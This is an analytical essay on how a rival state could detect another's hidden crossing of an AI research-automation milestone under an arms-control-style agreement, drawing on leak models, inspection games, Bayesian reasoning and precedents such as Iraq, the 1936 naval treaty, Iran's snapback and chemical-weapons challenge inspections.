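To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it, which gives a leak rate of about 4 per million people per year. A scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved 500 staff and also took about six years to come out, gives about 245 per million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, gives a rate close to the NSA's. Grimes used the lowest rate, to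 err in the conspirators' favour.

The Soviet Union's Biopreparat also had about 30,000 staff, and kept its secret for about 15 years until a defector exposed it. At the lowest rate, φ is about 0.115 and the chance of a leak within 15 years is 82 percent. The apparent match is hardly a test of the model, because 30,000 is also the NSA figure and the calculation only extends the PRISM case. A secret with an even chance of surviving six years has a 0.5 to the power of 2.5, or 18 percent, chance of surviving 15.

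The lead window may be closer to one year. The table applies the formula to different numbers of people, using Grimes's lowest and highest leak rates.

| People who know | Leak within 1 year, lowest rate | Leak within 1 year, highest rate | Leak within 15 years, lowest rate | Leak within 15 years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 11% | 63% | 82% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% | 6% | 96% |
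| 100 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 10% |

With 1,000 people and a one-year window, even the highest rate gives a smaller chance of detection than the 32 percent needed for deterrence in Gan's model. A secret that would almost certainly come out eventually could easily last long enough to be useful. (The 63 percent in the table is close to the most the formula can ever give for one year, even if everyone is certain to talk, because Grimes uses a yearly probability where the formula needs a rate. This makes little difference for small groups.)

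The leak rates are very uncertain. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only three cases, all of them exposed, and that nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Including those would lower the estimated rate. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks the cautious choice of other numbers more than offsets it.

Hagen also objects to counting everyone in an institution as a conspirator, since most NSA employees presumably knew nothing about PRISM. Correcting this would raise the estimated leak rate per person who knew. If only 300 people knew, the same method gives about 410 leaks per million people per year, up from 4 and above even the FBI rate. The two objections would change the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which matters more.

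Another critic, the philosopher M Dentith, argues that the three whistleblowers had found out what others were doing and were not conspirators themselves. Hagen thinks this goes a little too far, because all three worked for the institutions they exposed. Dentith's point is encouraging for B, because it means the people who might reveal a crossing include anyone at the company who could notice it, even if A's government never told them.

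Grimes also assumes that a single leak ends the secret. Hagen replies that people often ignore or disbelieve leaks, as American officials did with Soviet émigré scientists. The model gives the chance that somebody talks, and B's chance of detecting the crossing is lower than that if B might not believe the person.

### Fewer people need to know

Automation weakens this channel when B needs it most, because the number of human witnesses is likely to fall as A approaches the milestone. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit. An automated laboratory can do more work by running more copies of its agents, whereas a human research team usually has to recruit.

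Suppose 1,000 people at A's leading company know about the crossing, and automation steadily reduces that number to 100 over the next year. Using the corrected formula and the highest leak rate, the chance of a leak that year is 12 percent, compared with 20 percent if all 1,000 stayed. This assumes that people who leave can no longer reveal anything, which is unrealistic. A researcher who loses a job to an AI system still knows what the system can do, and may be angrier and freer to talk. If only 100 people had ever known, the chance of a leak would be about 2 percent.

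Baker and colleagues expect that, after the crossing, companies may still need leaders, people to oversee AI systems, and staff to build and maintain data centres. Maintenance staff could help reveal an undeclared site, but at a declared one they would probably learn little about whether people or AI systems were doing the research. The people who could reveal the crossing would mostly be a small group of managers and officials, who might also have the most to lose from doing so.

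Automation also makes secret sites more dangerous. Scher argues that AI research currently needs both chips and human experts, and perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Intelligence agencies can look for experts who change jobs or disappear from public view. Once AI can do the research, a covert project needs only the chips and a capable model, so B loses that source of clues.

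On the other hand, inspectors could monitor AI systems that do research much more closely than human researchers. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections, and the systems' work can leave detailed records. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A could break that requirement too, but someone would have to remove the training or decide to leave it out, and that person could become a whistleblower.

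## How the chance of detection affects whether the promise is believed

The chance of detection matters to B as well as to A, because B has to judge whether A has reached the milestone without reporting it. If A has reported nothing and B's intelligence agencies have found nothing, either A has not reached the milestone or it has and B has missed it.

### What B can infer from silence

Let c be the chance, in B's view, that A has crossed, before B takes the silence into account. Let p be the chance that B would have found a crossing by now. Assume that a state that has crossed always hides it, and that there are no false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that A has crossed despite the silence:

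c × (1 − p) / [c × (1 − p) + (1 − c)]

Suppose c and p are both 30 percent. In 100 such situations, A has crossed in 30, and B catches 9 of those. That leaves 21 hidden crossings and 70 cases in which A has nothing to report. B hears nothing in all 91, so the chance that A has crossed in any one of them is 21 in 91, or about 23 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other made-up starting points. The last column shows how good monitoring would have to be for silence to bring B's doubt down to 5 percent.

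| B's estimate beforehand | After silence, 30% detection | After silence, 90% detection | Detection needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 53% |
| 30% | 23% | 4% | 88% |
| 70% | 62% | 19% | 98% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% | 99.4% |

Finding no sign of a crossing reassures B least when the milestone is near. B barely needs monitoring while automated research is a distant prospect, but once most experts expect it any month, B needs far better monitoring than anyone knows how to build. If A's leading company keeps publishing figures like OpenAI's, B's starting estimate of the chance that A has crossed will rise every few months, and finding nothing will reassure it less each time. B also learns little from finding nothing just after a crossing, because it has had hardly any time to detect it.

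B's estimate also depends on A's reputation. If B thinks that a state in A's position would report a crossing half the time, the 23 percent falls to 13 and the 62 percent falls to 45. Good monitoring can improve B's estimate in the same way. If A expects to get caught and would rather comply than take the risk, B can take its silence as a sign that it has nothing to report. But this inference requires B to guess at A's payoffs and A to know how good the monitoring is.

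### Hedging before any breach

B can start protecting itself without proof that A has hidden a crossing, even if A has done nothing wrong. It could hold back safety research it had promised to share, stockpile chips, or decide not to report its own crossing of the milestone.

How much doubt B can live with depends on what it thinks mutual restraint is worth. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a trust dilemma. This is another name for the stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (The paper prints the last two numbers the other way round, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) If q is B's confidence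 that A is cooperating, B should cooperate when

10 × q > 2 × q + 1 × (1 − q)

This holds whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. That is right for their numbers, but it depends heavily on them. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, B needs to be more than 50 percent confident that A has not secretly crossed. A 62 percent chance that A has crossed leaves B 38 percent confident, so B would keep its promise if mutual restraint is worth 10 but break it if mutual restraint is worth 3.

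Hedging can also spread. A may notice B's stockpile and conclude that B does not intend to keep the agreement. If A then reaches the milestone, it may hide that fact only because it expects B to do the same.

### The inspection game

B can also spend money to reduce its doubt. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may want to break. B has no inspectors in A's laboratories yet, so an "inspection" here means any costly check, such as a major intelligence operation.

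Suppose each check is certain to reveal a crossing. If B always checked, A would never hide. B would then be paying for checks that never found anything, and would be tempted to stop. But if B stopped, A could safely hide, and B would want to start again. Constant inspection and certain honesty are therefore both unstable, and the only stable outcome is one in which A sometimes hides and B sometimes checks, each unpredictably.

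In the worked example from the section on A's choice, successful hiding is worth 80 to A, getting caught is worth 0, and complying is worth 50. For B, again with invented numbers, a check lowers B's payoff by 5, and missing a crossing is 50 worse than finding it in time. A is indifferent between hiding and complying when B checks 37.5 percent of the time. B is indifferent about checking when A hides 10 percent of the time, because 10 percent of 50 is 5. Since a crossing happens only once, the 10 percent is more naturally read as B's uncertainty about what A will do.

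Oddly, how often A cheats depends on B's payoffs, and how often B checks depends on A's. If A's payoff from being caught fell sharply, to −50, B would check only 23 percent of the time and A would hide the milestone just as often as before. If B lost half as much by checking, A would cheat half as often.

B could escape this if it could credibly commit in advance to checking 40 percent of the time, whatever happened. A would then do best by always complying. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) describes the inspector's aims as deterring illegal activity and, if that fails, detecting it as soon as possible. A binding promise would deter A from cheating, but B's government would have to keep paying for checks even though it expected them to find nothing.

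Real checks don't catch everything. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, studied how imperfect detection affects both sides' behaviour and found several paradoxes, including that the inspector uses verification technology less often when it is better. The same paradox appears in the example here if a check finds a crossing only some of the time.

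| Chance that a check finds a crossing | How often B checks | How often A hides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 20% |
| 75% | 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 37.5% | 10% |

If a check is more likely to find a crossing, B can deter A just as well while checking less often, so B saves money and A still cheats less. However, if a check finds a crossing less than 37.5 percent of the time, A will hide it even if B checks every time. The estimates given earlier for the chance that a secret shared by 1,000 people or fewer leaks within one year were all below 37.5 percent, so B may well be in this position if it relies on leaks.

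### Better tests and false alarms

Both models so far assume that B never accuses A wrongly. This leaves out half of what makes a monitoring system good. A system that reports a crossing every day will catch every crossing, and is useless. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects for this reason to grading verification by its chance of detecting a violation, as the US intelligence community did in 1979. (On that scale, 30 percent counted as "low" confidence.)

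O'Neill analyzed what happens when an observer gets a better test and the other side knows about it. The percentages come from a game-theoretic model in which the observer does not know how strongly the other side wants to cheat.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Signals guilt if the other side has cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Signals guilt if it has not | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the other side cheats | 53% | 12% |
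| Chance that it has cheated, after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |
| Chance that it has cheated, after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |

A "guilty" signal from the improved test is less convincing than before, even though the test is better in nearly every way and an "innocent" signal is now very reassuring. The observer expects hardly anyone to risk cheating against such a good test, so a "guilty" signal is as likely to be a mistake as a violation.

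O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. By that standard, they could have rejected the better system. B should likewise expect good monitoring to leave ambiguity. It would seldom raise an alarm, and when it did, B's ministers might reasonably be evenly divided over whether A had reached the milestone.

In another of O'Neill's examples, a better test slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, though both sides still prefer it. The new test is good at avoiding false alarms if the observer waits for strong evidence, so the observer becomes more cautious about accusing and the other side cheats more.

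### Why states refuse the monitoring that would reassure their rivals

States seldom agree to more monitoring, despite its benefits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. B needs to see enough to be sure that A is complying, but the same access may show B how to beat A in a war or an arms race.

In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would prefer to exploit what it learns. If no level of monitoring does both, no deal is possible. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when a state could cheat quickly and gain a lot by it, and both may be true of a state with automated research and a short lead window.

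Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was sure to be detected. In principle, an outside monitor that reported only whether a state was complying would remove the trade-off, provided both sides trusted it.

Their historical cases fit quite well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it did not want France to see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union overcame a similar problem in the INF Treaty. American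 officials devised a sensor for a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. This figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

Automated research has no obvious equivalent of the factory sensor. To learn whether a person or an AI chose an experiment, an inspector would probably have to read the plans and logs, and would also learn A's research methods, which B could then copy.

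### Iraq in 2003

Iraq is the clearest example of the danger of false alarms, because it was invaded largely over weapons it did not have. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Because Iraq had lied earlier, its denials alone had little credibility.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They based this almost entirely on presumption, and because Iraq was good at concealment, the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. The formula for silence gives this result when observers start out confident that a programme exists and doubt they would detect it. If analysts are 90 percent sure of a programme and think they would have only a 10 percent chance of finding it, finding nothing lowers their estimate to 89 percent.

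Iraq could have helped its case by opening everything, but it blocked inspectors from presidential palaces and from its Special Security Office. American officials took this as a sign of guilt. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office had been responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam Hussein also lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its people in inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

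A refusal is therefore good evidence of guilt only if innocent states seldom refuse. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A has reached the milestone, and that a guilty A would refuse inspectors 95 percent of the time. If an innocent A would refuse 20 percent of the time, a refusal raises B's estimate to 67 percent. If an innocent A would refuse 80 percent of the time to protect its secrets, the estimate rises only to 34 percent. B may mistakenly use the first calculation when the second is correct, as the United States apparently did with Iraq.

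Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq could have proved its innocence and the war would not have happened. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, as evidence that intrusive inspection could settle the question. Their argument is a little too optimistic, because the group had an occupying army behind it and Washington wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm him.

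A would have an even harder negative to prove than Iraq, which had to show that certain objects did not exist. A would have to show that its AI was not yet doing most of the research, under a definition that honest experts dispute.

### Is automated research in the "dead zone"?

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 weapons technologies by two properties. A technology is distinguishable if outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It is integrated if it is widely used across the armed forces and the economy, so that inspectors checking one thing would learn about many others. Because some technologies changed over time, the paper counts 29 episodes in all.

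| Distinguishable | Integrated | Example | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Limits, with various kinds of monitoring |
| Yes | Yes | Warships | Limits, checked by each side's own intelligence |
| No | No | Nuclear technology | Limits, with intrusive inspections |
| No | Yes | Cyber weapons | Nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a dead zone, because states need intrusive inspections but allowing them is too risky. It contains five episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biological technology since 1953. Only biological technology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification.

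Technologies can move into the dead zone, as space technology did. In the 1960s the United States thought it could tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said that the Shuttle would never be a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check, and the talks failed.

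The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five episodes, and the study lists no attempt to negotiate limits on motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that political relations also affected the outcomes.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because it will look like civilian AI and both will be widespread. In a triggered agreement, B has to distinguish automated research from research that people lead, which looks at least as difficult on their four tests of distinguishability. The chips and data centres can stay the same, so physical features and patterns of deployment reveal little. The development path is the same too, because a company improves its research agents while building better products. And conversion can be very fast if it only requires letting the agents choose their own experiments.

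Integration is also high, because the same models do research, write ordinary software and serve customers. An inspector who studied them would therefore learn a lot about A's industry and perhaps its armed forces.

This is still an analogy, because Vaynman and Volpe left means of production out of their data, and automated research is a means of producing AI, not a weapon. They say including such technologies would have added cases without an agreement, but that states had little to gain from restricting most of them. Automated research might be different if governments come to fear it enough.

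Katzke and Futerman think states are unlikely to control AI in general but might be able to control superintelligence. They argue that building it would require the very largest data centres, which satellites can see and most civilian AI does not need. Superintelligence is also not part of the economy, because nobody has built it yet. States could reduce the remaining risk by keeping these data centres separate from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman also expect states to accept that some secrets will leak, because the danger they would avoid is so great.

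That is a decent argument for a ban on superintelligence projects, but it helps much less with a hidden crossing, which can take place in a data centre that B has been watching for years. Automated research is also already part of the economy, since AI companies depend on agents for a growing share of their work. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or find methods that needed much less computing power. Automated research might well produce such methods, so the features that make a superintelligence project visible could fade after a crossing.

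### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

States could try to build tools that reveal more about compliance and less about everything else, but Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that AI will make it easier both to detect violations and to extract other sensitive information. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare large training runs in advance. Software that can spot an undeclared run in the monitoring data can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI will find in data the inspectors have kept.

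Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. Fear of spying leads the inspected state to provide less data, which leaves the other side less sure of compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Stronger monitoring can therefore reduce the range of terms both sides would accept.

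Suppose B needs 50 units of access to trust A, and A can safely allow 60. With a better analytical tool, B then needs only 40. But the tool also makes each unit more revealing, so A can safely allow only 35, and the two can no longer reach a deal that was possible before.

Better monitoring could easily make a deal more likely instead, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. In one case from Coe and Vaynman's history, it made a deal possible. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Daley's argument is strongest when the monitor depends on access that the other side grants, as it probably would for research inside a laboratory. To limit the damage, Daley proposes "filterability", which means the inspected state can check exactly what the inspectors collected,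 kept and passed on. He admits that this may not work against a hostile state.

Technical results cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. Both sides chose their number by political judgement. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

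### After detection

Suppose B finds the hidden crossing and is sure of it. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He asked "after detection—what?" in *Foreign Affairs* the following January.

The RAND study covers four kinds of consequences of a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, take military measures to get back to where it would have been without the agreement, or go further than that.

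The third of these would hardly hurt A, because B has been developing AI at full speed all along and has little restraint to give up. B would have to rely on opinion and political pressure, or be willing to leave A worse off than if the two had never signed. The protests to Moscow over biological weapons show how little pressure can achieve when the injured countries want other things from the violator.

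B may also hesitate to publish what it knows, since doing so could expose a spy or help A hide better next time. Daley points out that if B finds out only after A has trained a much stronger model and copied it, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that B acts on what it detects. In the worked example, A complies if it faces at least a 37.5 percent chance of the full penalty. Suppose that B's monitoring would catch 90 percent of hidden crossings, but A thinks that B would act on only 40 percent of those and that A would lose nothing from the rest. A then expects a 36 percent chance of a penalty, so it hides the crossing. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as tighter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets, but B would still have to impose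 them on a rival that might by then be well ahead.

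## Triggers that do not depend on the state's own report

Under the basic agreement, A can keep the obligations from starting by doing nothing. Drafters could instead have them start if A stays silent, if B triggers them, on a set date, or once computing power reaches a set amount. No AI agreement uses any of these triggers yet, but older agreements on warships, nuclear sanctions and chemical weapons used similar ones, with mixed results.

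### Making a state show that it has not crossed

One option is to reverse the burden of proof. A would have to show B regularly, for example every three months, that people still do most of the research at A's leading company, using kinds of evidence both countries agreed on when they signed. If A misses the deadline or the evidence falls short, the agreement treats A as having reached the milestone, and the inspections and the slowdown begin.

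The closest precedent is the London Naval Treaty of 1936, between Britain, France, the United States and several British dominions. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Japan, the naval power that worried the others most, did not join. Article 25, the escalator clause, therefore let the parties exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship that broke them. A party first had to notify the others, consult them and wait three months, according to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand.

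By early 1938 there were many reports that Japan was building oversized battleships, but no proof. On 5 February the three powers asked Japan directly. Britain wanted an answer by 20 February, and said that without satisfactory assurances it would be "compelled to assume" the reports were true, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938). On 12 February Japan refused to give any information or assurances, according to the British foreign secretary's statement in Hansard (1938).

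The treaty did not say that a refusal counted as proof. The US secretary of state, Hull (1938), admitted in a telegram that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but thought that Japan's refusal itself affected American security. Johnson, the American chargé d'affaires in London, said in a telegram that France could not confirm the reports either and feared having to build larger ships. British officials had told the Japanese ambassador that they might be satisfied if Japan stated that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build oversized ships, gave its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and agreed to warn the others of any change. Japan would not have had to publish the figures.

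No such assurance came. Britain invoked the clause around the end of March, and on 30 June the three powers raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hansard records that Britain had wanted a lower one. In 1937 a US State Department telegram had mentioned the fear that using the clause would bring "the whole Treaty system to the ground". That was too pessimistic, since the parties agreed on a new limit, although war broke out in 1939.

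The three powers had guessed correctly, as Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. But most foreign naval attachés in Tokyo expected ships of about 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns, according to an essay on NavWeaps. The guns were 18.1-inch, and American experts who studied a photograph in 1944 put the ship at 60,000 tons or more. Japan's refusal was good evidence that it had exceeded the limit, but it did not show by how much. B would likewise not know how far A's automated research had gone.

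The escalator clause was easy to apply because it only released the other powers from their own limits and required nothing of Japan. In an AI agreement, A would have to admit inspectors and slow down. If it refused, B would face an open withdrawal, which is still better for B than a hidden crossing. In the worked example, undetected hiding is worth 80 to A, getting caught 0, complying 50 and withdrawing 40. If silence leads to the same result as withdrawal, it is worth only 40, so A does better by complying unless it can forge the evidence.

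Forgery also involves more people and more records than silence does, and that extra cost lowers the chance of detection needed to deter A.

The main weakness is that an honest state may fail to prove its innocence, especially when experts disagree about what counts as automated research. If an honest A has a 5 percent chance of failing to satisfy B each quarter, the chance of at least one failure over three years is 46 percent. Each failure would slow both countries down needlessly.

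### Letting any party start the process

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Unusually, any country in the deal could trigger the return of the sanctions, known as snapback, by notifying the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Russia and China can veto new sanctions, but they could not veto the return of the old ones, because a veto could only block the resolution keeping them lifted.

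France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback mechanism on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Six earlier UN resolutions came back into force on 27 September, according to the three governments' statement, published by the German Federal Foreign Office.

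The mechanism therefore worked as designed, despite opposition from two permanent members of the Council, but it did not restore the inspectors' access. The Europeans had complained that nobody was monitoring some of the most worrying sites, and Iran responded to the sanctions by moving to suspend its latest deal with the International Atomic Energy Agency. B would have the same problem if it mainly wanted access to A's laboratories.

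Parties can also abuse such a right, or others may think they have. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members said the notification was invalid, and the UN Secretariat did not restore the sanctions, according to a statement by critics of the 2025 snapback in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports that in 2025 Iran argued the Europeans had lost the right through their own conduct and had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Britain replied that it only had to notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. A trigger that requires only a belief is fast, but it does little to prevent false accusations.

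In the AI agreement, B could declare that A had crossed, and the obligations would begin for both countries after 30 days. B would have some reason to be careful, because it would have to slow down too. In the earlier example, B loses 50 if it misses a crossing. If it loses 20 from a needless slowdown, it should accuse A once it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 20/70, or 29 percent. If B is behind and would lose only 5 from a slowdown, the threshold falls to 9 percent. If B would gain overall even from a needless slowdown, it should accuse A immediately, however unlikely a crossing is.

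A can work this out before signing. The agreement could require the accuser to open its own laboratories first, or limit each country to one accusation a year, but a country that badly wanted the leader to slow down would accuse it anyway.

### Using a date or an amount of computing

If the obligations begin on a fixed date, A gains nothing under the agreement by hiding its crossing. The 1936 naval treaty also contained such a deadline. It limited battleships' guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted the smaller size by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose without anyone having to prove anything.

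But the deadline came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. Japanese diplomats would not reveal their answer early, so Britain had to build those ships with 14-inch guns, according to the Navy General Board.

A fixed start date for AI obligations could easily be wrong by years. Suppose the obligations begin on 1 January 2029, and A is equally likely to reach the milestone at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. There is a 50 percent chance that A reaches it before the obligations begin, and a 25 percent chance that it does so more than a year before, in which case it could use a whole twelve-month lead window without breaking any rule. In the other half of cases, both countries slow down up to two years before either would have automated its research. Companies would also have a reason to rush as the date approached.

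A computing trigger follows events a little more closely. The obligations might begin when a company trains a model with more than a set amount of computing, or when a country's declared data centres reach a set capacity. B depends less on A's word here, because it can estimate the size of large data centres from satellite images. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and puts the burden of arguing otherwise on the developer.

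Better methods let developers do more with the same chips, and Aarne and Petrie point out that dangerous work could eventually need less computing than any fixed threshold. If the computing needed to automate research fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold that was correct when the treaty was signed would be nine times too high two years later. The parties could schedule annual reductions in the threshold, but they would have to guess how fast methods will improve. The trigger could also fire too early, for example if A built data centres only to serve more customers.

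### Inspections on demand

B's suspicion could trigger an inspection instead of the slowdown itself. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a state facing a challenge inspection may get only 12 hours' notice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, can stop an abusive request only if 31 of the 41 members of its Executive Council, a three-quarters majority, vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

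The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections are impressive, but no state is known to have used them. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. Tucker wrote that states might hold back for political reasons, to protect intelligence sources, or for fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

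A challenge inspection might also find nothing conclusive. It lasts up to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. Tucker thought inspectors were more likely to find suspicious discrepancies than chemical shells. If they found neither in a state that was cheating, the accuser would have helped that state look innocent.

Powerful states also have options other than requesting an inspection, including military force. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

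States still seem to prefer milder steps. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general said that some members had asked for explanations about alleged chemical weapons in Sudan, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). A state that receives such a request has ten days to answer. The Executive Council was still examining the allegations at the end of the month, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). The director-general has told the Council that the OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025), so a government always has to make the accusation.

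Challenge inspections may have deterred cheating without anyone using them. But the United States openly accused Iran of cheating and still did not request one, so having the right to request an inspection evidently did not settle its doubts.

Under an AI agreement, inspectors could use the 84 hours to read experiment logs and interview researchers. The great advantage is that a false alarm would disrupt A's work for a few days instead of forcing it to slow down. But if A thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that B would dare to request an inspection, and a 75 percent chance that the inspection would find the crossing, it would put its chance of getting caught at 15 percent, far below the 37.5 percent needed to deter it.

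A yearly quota of inspections would help, because B could inspect without accusing anyone. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In the AI example, if B made two routine inspections within the lead window, each with an independent 25 percent chance of finding the crossing, the chance that at least one would find it would be 44 percent.

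Inspectors would also need access to sensitive buildings. In Tucker's report, a British official concluded from practice inspections at government sites that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. This is encouraging, but those inspections were exercises, and they did not involve a laboratory whose research methods a rival could copy.

### Rewarding states that report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can save money by giving milder penalties to offenders who confess, without encouraging more offences. Suppose a factory that spills chemicals has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, so its expected fine is $100,000. If the regulator offers a fine of just under $100,000 to factories that report their own spills, confessing is slightly cheaper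 for them than risking the full fine. Spilling still costs almost as much as before, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence.

The regulator saves money because it no longer has to investigate factories whose owners confess. Owners who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a small, certain fine instead of risking a large one. But the regulator must keep looking for violations at the other factories, or owners will have little reason to confess.

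Kaplow and Shavell's argument assumes that an authority can set the penalties and keep its promises, but A and B have no court above them. If A confesses, B has the proof it lacked and could punish A anyway. Libya's experience will not reassure A. Libya admitted to secret nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003 and gave them up, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The intervention was not about the weapons programmes, but North Korea has cited it as a reason to keep its own.

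Even if A trusted B, leniency would not make up for poor detection. Suppose A has hidden its crossing for six months and has a 20 percent chance of getting caught in the rest of the lead window. Continuing to hide is worth 80 percent of 80, or 64. To get a confession now, B would have to make it worth more than 64 to A. But an honest report on the first day is worth only 50, so A would do better to hide first and confess later.

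If the remaining chance of detection is 50 percent, continuing to hide is worth 40. A would then come forward if a late confession were worth 45, and reporting on time would still be better. But if A's government had judged the odds correctly, a chance that high throughout the lead window would have deterred it from hiding at all. Leniency would therefore mainly help with governments that had misjudged the odds, or new ones that had inherited a secret, as in Greece.

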